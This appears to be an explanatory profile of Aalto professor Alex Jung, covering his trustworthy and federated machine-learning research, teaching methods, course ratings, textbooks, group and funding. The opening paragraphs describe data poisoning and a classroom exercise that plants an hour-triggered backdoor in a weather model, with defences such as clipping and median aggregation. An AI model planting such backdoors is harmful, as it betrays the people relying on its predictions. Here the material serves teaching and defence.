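Attackers can also tamper with the data on some devices, known as data poisoning. The effect spreads by one edge per round, so in a connected network it can eventually reach devices whose own data are clean. Some attackers want to make the predictions useless, while others plant a backdoor, so that the model works normally except on inputs they have chosen. In one exercise, Jung has students build a backdoor into a weather model that is triggered only at a particular hour, such as between three and four in the morning.

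A bad neighbour's influence on a device depends on α, the weight GTVMin puts on differences between neighbours. For the two devices with estimates of 10 and 14, under the squared penalty, a change in one device's value shifts the other's update by 50% of that change at α = 1 and by 80% at α = 4. Jung therefore recommends a small α and few neighbours for robustness. But similar devices can pool their information well only if α is large and the network is well connected.

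Some defences avoid this choice. A device can clip extreme values from its neighbours, or leave them out and average the rest. If it uses the network Lasso and has no data of its own, it takes a kind of median of its neighbours' models, so an honest majority limits the damage. These defences rely on attackers looking different from honest devices, so they could also discount an honest weather station in Lapland whose neighbours are mostly further south.

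### When the requirements conflict

Robust methods reduce the influence of unusual examples, which conflicts with fairness methods that increase the influence of small groups, whose examples are often unusual. Privacy also conflicts with fairness, because engineers need data on ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, and the privacy requirement gives them reason not to collect it. In other cases the requirements agree. For example, a shallow decision tree is easier to follow and also leaks less personal information, provided each of its final branches covers several people.

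Pfau and Jung acknowledge that privacy and explainability can both reduce accuracy. In the journal version of *Engineering Trustworthy AI*, they call technical design "only one pillar" of trustworthy AI and leave the balancing of rights to legal experts working with AI experts. They add that organisational, contractual and educational factors matter. This is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest decisions outside the method. An engineer can make a system more private by lowering ε or more robust by raising η, but the guidelines do not specify acceptable values for either.

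Accountability fits the approach least well. In the preprint, Pfau and Jung call for regular independent audits, outside teams that probe a system for weaknesses, and developers who can justify their decisions. These are tasks for organisations and can't be written into a loss function. Jung's textbook has a section on each of the other six requirements but none on accountability.

Jung describes a test that an auditor could use to check a claim of differential privacy. The auditor runs the system on synthetic datasets that differ in one private attribute, then trains a model to guess the attribute from the output. Accurate guesses cast doubt on the claim, but poor guesses do not prove it, because a better model might guess correctly.

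The approach also depends on developers wanting to follow it. Cambridge Analytica built its profiles deliberately, and more accurate and robust facial recognition would make the surveillance of Uyghurs more effective. Preventing such uses is a matter for law and politics more than engineering.

### Regulation and advanced AI

On its website, Jung's Aalto Machine Learning Research Group describes its subject as machine learning that respects human agency, oversight and fundamental rights. Jung writes mostly about harms from systems already in use. In the journal article, he and Pfau present their proposals as a step towards, but not a guarantee of, compliance with the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law.

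A limited web search found no posts, talks or interviews in which Jung discusses the AI Act, advanced AI or extinction risk, and his Aalto University profile does not mention them. The search did not cover social media, recorded talks or sources in Finnish or German, so he may have commented there.

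## How does he teach machine learning, and what roles does he hold now?

When Jung arrived at Aalto in August 2015, he took over "Machine Learning: Basic Principles", one of the university's main courses in the field. He redesigned it within three years. He writes on his website that he based the new design on feedback from several thousand students.

### Answering students like journal reviewers

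Jung answers his students' comments in response letters, much as researchers answer journal reviewers. He quotes a comment, often a critical one, and writes below it what he will do differently next time.

Jung (2022), in *Teaching Portfolio*, includes several of these letters along with Aalto's survey results. For "Basic Principles" the results were as follows:

| Autumn | Enrolled students | Share who answered the survey | Average rating (1 = fair, 5 = excellent) |
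|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 224 | 50% | 3.3 |
| 2016 | 342 | 63% | 3.5 |
| 2017 | 462 | 51% | 3.3 |
| 2018 | 774 | 77% | 4.0 |

The rating hardly changed until it jumped in 2018, when Jung first taught the course alone. Aalto's records list nine teachers for the 2017 edition, so the jump may be due as much to having a single lecturer as to three years of feedback.

The Department of Computer Science named Jung its Teacher of the Year in 2018. Aalto University's *Assistant Professor Alex Jung elected Computer Science teacher of the year 2018* (2018) reports 28 proposals and 18 nominees. A board of professors, a planning officer and student representatives chose the winner, who received 1,000 euros. The announcement also says that enrolment had more than tripled in three years and that students had become much more satisfied. The rise in satisfaction is better evidence of good teaching than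 the rise in enrolment because, as Jung points out, demand for machine learning courses was growing anyway.

The letters show more clearly how Jung uses student feedback. In 2021 he and Stephan Sigg taught a new bachelor's course, "Machine Learning", to 872 students. Many complained that after weeks of theory quizzes they had to complete a whole project without any practice. For 2022 Jung replaced the quizzes with short programming tasks, demonstrated code in the lectures and reserved the second half of the course for the project. The share of respondents who agreed that the teaching methods supported their learning rose from 60% to 79%, while the share who expected to benefit from what they had learnt hardly changed, from 85% to 87%. These results are consistent with the new tasks having helped, but the two surveys covered different students.

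A similar change had less effect in "Deep Learning with Python". Students complained in 2020 that the course required no programming. Jung then added coding assignments, and the average rating rose from 4.0 to 4.1, though far fewer students answered the second survey.

Jung does not give students everything they ask for. Several objected that beginners were grading each other's projects, which counted for 40% of the mark. He kept the peer grading but had teaching assistants step in where the grades disagreed. Other students said they could not program and felt lost. He replied that the next edition would focus more on programming, which suited the majority but probably made the course harder for those who could not program.

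Jung also thinks a teacher can ask for too much feedback during a course. He compares this to "asking kids for decisions that should be taken by the parent". He advises against changing the schedule once a course has begun.

### Data, model and loss

Students from all six of Aalto's schools take the bachelor's course, and many know only basic statistics and calculus. Jung concluded that the traditional way of teaching machine learning did not suit them. He breaks each method into the same three parts instead of presenting a long series of separate methods. *Components of Machine Learning* (Jung, 2019) sets out these parts as the data, the model (here the whole family of candidate predictors) and the loss function.

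His standard example is linear regression. Suppose flats of 40, 60 and 80 square metres sold for 160,000, 240,000 and 440,000 euros, and the task is to predict the price of a 50-square-metre flat. The data are the three areas with their prices. A very simple model contains all predictors that multiply the area by a fixed price per square metre, and the usual loss is the squared error. Minimising this loss gives a price of about 4,830 euros per square metre, so the predicted price is about 241,000 euros.

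Changing one part at a time gives a different method and a different answer:

| What changes | Predicted price of the 50 m² flat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 241,000 euros |
| Loss: absolute instead of squared error | 200,000 euros |
| Model: any straight line, not only those through zero | 210,000 euros |
| Data: the square of the area instead of the area | 174,000 euros |

The absolute error gives less weight to the expensive flat, so the prediction follows the other two, which both cost 4,000 euros per square metre. Three sales are too few to show which choice is best. In practice, one would compare the predictions with the prices of flats left out of the training data.

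Larger changes lead to methods that look quite different from linear regression. Jung explains in *A Three-Component Perspective on Machine Learning* that a different choice of model gives deep learning, while reinforcement learning uses reward signals to construct the loss. A student who understands one method therefore already knows what to ask about the next. Jung and Pfau use the same three choices in their proposals for trustworthy AI.

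The choices overlap here too, since one could keep the area as it is and treat the squaring as part of the model.

A more serious problem is that the three parts leave out the optimisation method, which searches the model for the predictor with the smallest loss. In *Machine Learning*, a tutorial that grew out of his lecture notes, Jung (2018) had earlier listed model, loss and optimisation method as the choices that define a machine learning method. The 2019 paper listed data, model and loss instead, and covered computation mainly by requiring that the predictors be feasible to compute.

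This makes no difference for the flats, because every correct procedure finds the same price per square metre. But two training runs of a deep network with the same data, model and loss can produce different predictors if they start from different values or use different step sizes. The three components then describe the problem but do not fully determine the result.

After the 2021 course, one student reported having thought that ERM and gradient descent, which improves a predictor in many small steps, were parts of one particular model. Jung promised to explain that both are general tools that work with many combinations of data, model and loss. He also welcomed the student's suggestion of a diagram that would grow as the course introduced new methods.

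### In the lecture hall

Jung finds that students seldom concentrate for more than 10 to 15 minutes, so he tries to ask them a question every five to ten minutes. He thinks 20 minutes at the blackboard can be more useful than a 90-minute slide show, if students then know enough to start an exercise. At one time he tried to give as few lectures as possible, but reconsidered when he noticed that some students came mainly to meet each other.

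He also has the whole hall name the three components in unison, which he compares to football fans singing in a stadium. This seems to help students remember the components, since one wrote of never forgetting them. To teach students to use them, Jung relies on exercises in which they program a method themselves soon after learning it.

He prefers programming tasks and projects to written exams because he doubts that 20 to 30 assistants would mark handwritten derivations from up to 1,000 students consistently. His students pointed out that peer grading has the same problem.

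By the end of 2022 Jung had taken no formal courses in pedagogy. He said he had been too busy teaching and hoped to take some later.

### Beyond the main course

The bachelor's course grew to 904 students in 2022. Jung also created "Artificial Intelligence", which he taught with Tomi Janhunen, and two programming courses with Shamsiiat Abdurakhmanova, "Machine Learning with Python" and "Deep Learning with Python". The programming courses are open to adult learners through FITech, a network of Finnish universities.

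"Machine Learning with Python" ran three times in 2020 and drew 1,533 enrolments. The group's own Aalto University teaching page describes it as FITech's most popular course from 2020 to 2024. Its average ratings in 2020 were 4.1 and 4.2, higher than those of the large bachelor's course. But only 22% to 34% of students answered the surveys, and people who drop out of an online course are probably less likely to respond.

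His course on federated learning began as a 2022 pilot with 23 students. That year he was also the main teacher of a summer school on human-centred machine learning for Unite!, an alliance of European universities. He has also taught professionals through Aalto's executive education company, including a yearly diploma programme in AI from 2019 to 2022.

Much of his teaching is individual supervision. His portfolio lists 57 master's theses up to December 2022, two of them unfinished. Many came from companies such as Ericsson, Nokia and ABB, and their subjects range from intrusion detection to restaurant menus. One student worked with the Dutch Red Cross on recognising damaged buildings after disasters. Jung asks students to grade their own theses using the same form he will use. He prefers to keep some distance from students so that they do not take criticism personally.

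In *Developing a Machine Learning Curriculum*, a blog post from December 2024, Jung says he wants to add more material on explainable AI, federated learning and trustworthy AI. He also sees a need for law courses, because engineers who deploy AI systems have to know about data protection and accountability.

### The textbook and the dictionary

The 2018 tutorial developed into *Machine Learning: The Basics*, which Springer published in 2022. Jung also offers it as a free draft. The book is organised around data, model and loss, and one chapter identifies these three choices in common methods. *Meet the Professor Alex Jung* (2025), Aalto University's announcement for an alumni webinar, calls it the first textbook on machine learning written in Finland. His second textbook, on federated learning, followed in 2026.

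*The Aalto Dictionary of Machine Learning* is a free, multilingual glossary that grew out of the same courses. The March 2026 edition has seven authors, six at Aalto and one at the École normale supérieure in Lyon (Jung, Olioumtsevits et al., 2026). An interactive map on Jung's project website shows how the terms relate to each other. A glossary is useful because different fields often have different names for the same thing. For example, statisticians use "covariate" for what engineers call a "feature".

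In Aalto University's *A need for nuance*, an article about newly tenured professors, Jung said the fundamental principles of machine learning are part of high school mathematics in Finland. This is true of the flats example, where the total squared error is a quadratic function of the price per square metre, and a pupil who can differentiate can find its minimum. It is much less true of Jung's own research, such as the theorem on when GTVMin finds the right clusters.

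### Associate professor and head of a group

Jung is now a tenured associate professor, and was probably promoted in the first months of 2023. He was still an assistant professor in 2021, and a Shanghai Jiao Tong University profile that mentions the 2022 textbook also gives him that title. His teaching portfolio of December 2022 reads like part of an application for tenure. By 14 May 2023 he was using the new title in a list of the theses he supervised, *Master Thesis Supervision at Aalto Univerity* (Jung, 2023).

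In November 2025 his group had four postdoctoral researchers, eight doctoral students and two teaching assistants. Aalto University gives a topic for only three of them:

- Konstantina Olioumtsevits, a postdoctoral researcher and the dictionary's second author, works on making machine learning understandable.
- Abdurakhmanova, also a postdoctoral researcher, studies FL between devices with different kinds of model.
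- Pfau is writing a doctoral thesis on AI regulation and "surveillance capitalism", the business of profiting from personal data.

Ekkehard Schnoor, a postdoctoral researcher, led the papers on concept activation vectors. The doctoral student Xu Yang began in 2022 with machine learning over networks as a tentative topic. That year, Jung was supervising Pfau's project jointly with Katri Havu, a law professor at the University of Helsinki. Two of his earlier doctoral students had finished by then, Nguyen Tran in 2020 with a thesis on networked data and Roope Tervo in 2021 with one on forecasting the effects of weather.

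Aalto University now lists fairness alongside FL and explainable AI as a focus of the group, and healthcare and communications among its applications. Jung is also a member of the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, a joint research institute of Aalto and the University of Helsinki. On his Aalto staff profile, he sums up his interest as when and how machine learning is possible for a given application.

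### Who pays for the research

Two grants from 2024 total almost 1.1 million euros. The Research Council of Finland awarded 589,602 euros to MATHFUL, which runs until 2028. Research.fi dates the decision to 13 June 2024. The Jane and Aatos Erkko Foundation, a private Finnish foundation, gave 498,000 euros to TRUST-FELT, according to Research.fi. The public descriptions of the two projects are almost identical, so it is hard to tell how the work is divided between them.

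The third project, "Forward-Looking AI Governance in Banking & Insurance" (FLAIG), is more applied. In *Towards Trustworthy AI via Federated and Explainable Machine Learning*, Jung reports that it is supported by Business Finland, the government agency that funds innovation, but does not state the amount. Banks and insurers are a natural place to try out his ideas because they make decisions about individuals that customers and regulators may want explained.

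### The link with FCAI

Jung's documented tie to the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), a research network that includes Aalto, is fairly loose. He coordinates its special interest group on FL, which is meant to bring together researchers from different institutions. The plan was to hold a seminar at Aalto every two months, start a mailing list and organise events with FCAI's groups on edge AI and health.

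The group lists twelve members. Six are at Aalto, including Jung and Simo Särkkä, and three are at the University of Helsinki, including Antti Honkela. Tampere University, the University of Oulu and LUT University have one each. LUT's member is Pedro Nardelli, with whom Jung developed his measure of explainability.

Two of the group's three research programmes, on networks of devices and on explanations, are Jung's own subjects. The third is about reducing the radio traffic and energy that FL needs. For example, if an electricity meter transmits only when consumption crosses a threshold, the receiver can infer without a transmission that consumption has not crossed it. The researchers want to apply the same principle to devices that train models together.

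It is unclear whether the group is still active. Its web page cites a journal article from 2024, so someone has probably updated it since the group began. But the page still describes the seminar as a plan and lists no meeting dates.

### Awards, journals and the union

In January 2018 Jung received a machine learning research award from Amazon. According to a profile from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, he has been an associate editor of *IEEE Signal Processing Letters* and a member of the editorial board of Springer's journal *Machine Learning*. He also chaired the Finnish chapter for signal processing and for circuits and systems at the IEEE, the international engineering association. The profile dates from 2022 or later, and he may have given up some of these posts since then.

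Jung has also been active in the Finnish Union of University Researchers and Teachers (FUURT). He joined the board of its Aalto association in 2019 and represented the association on the national board in 2021. In FUURT's *Five questions* interview that year, he said he wanted to be an easy first contact for researchers starting on the tenure track who did not know what the union offered.

He said these colleagues were under "immense pressure". They compete for grants against senior professors who have tenure. He added that, unlike those professors, they also feel pressed to teach a lot, because teaching counts heavily in decisions on their promotion. Jung was speaking for a union and had not yet been promoted himself, so he was not a neutral observer. But he knew the workload well, as his own courses had drawn more than 2,000 enrolments in 2020.
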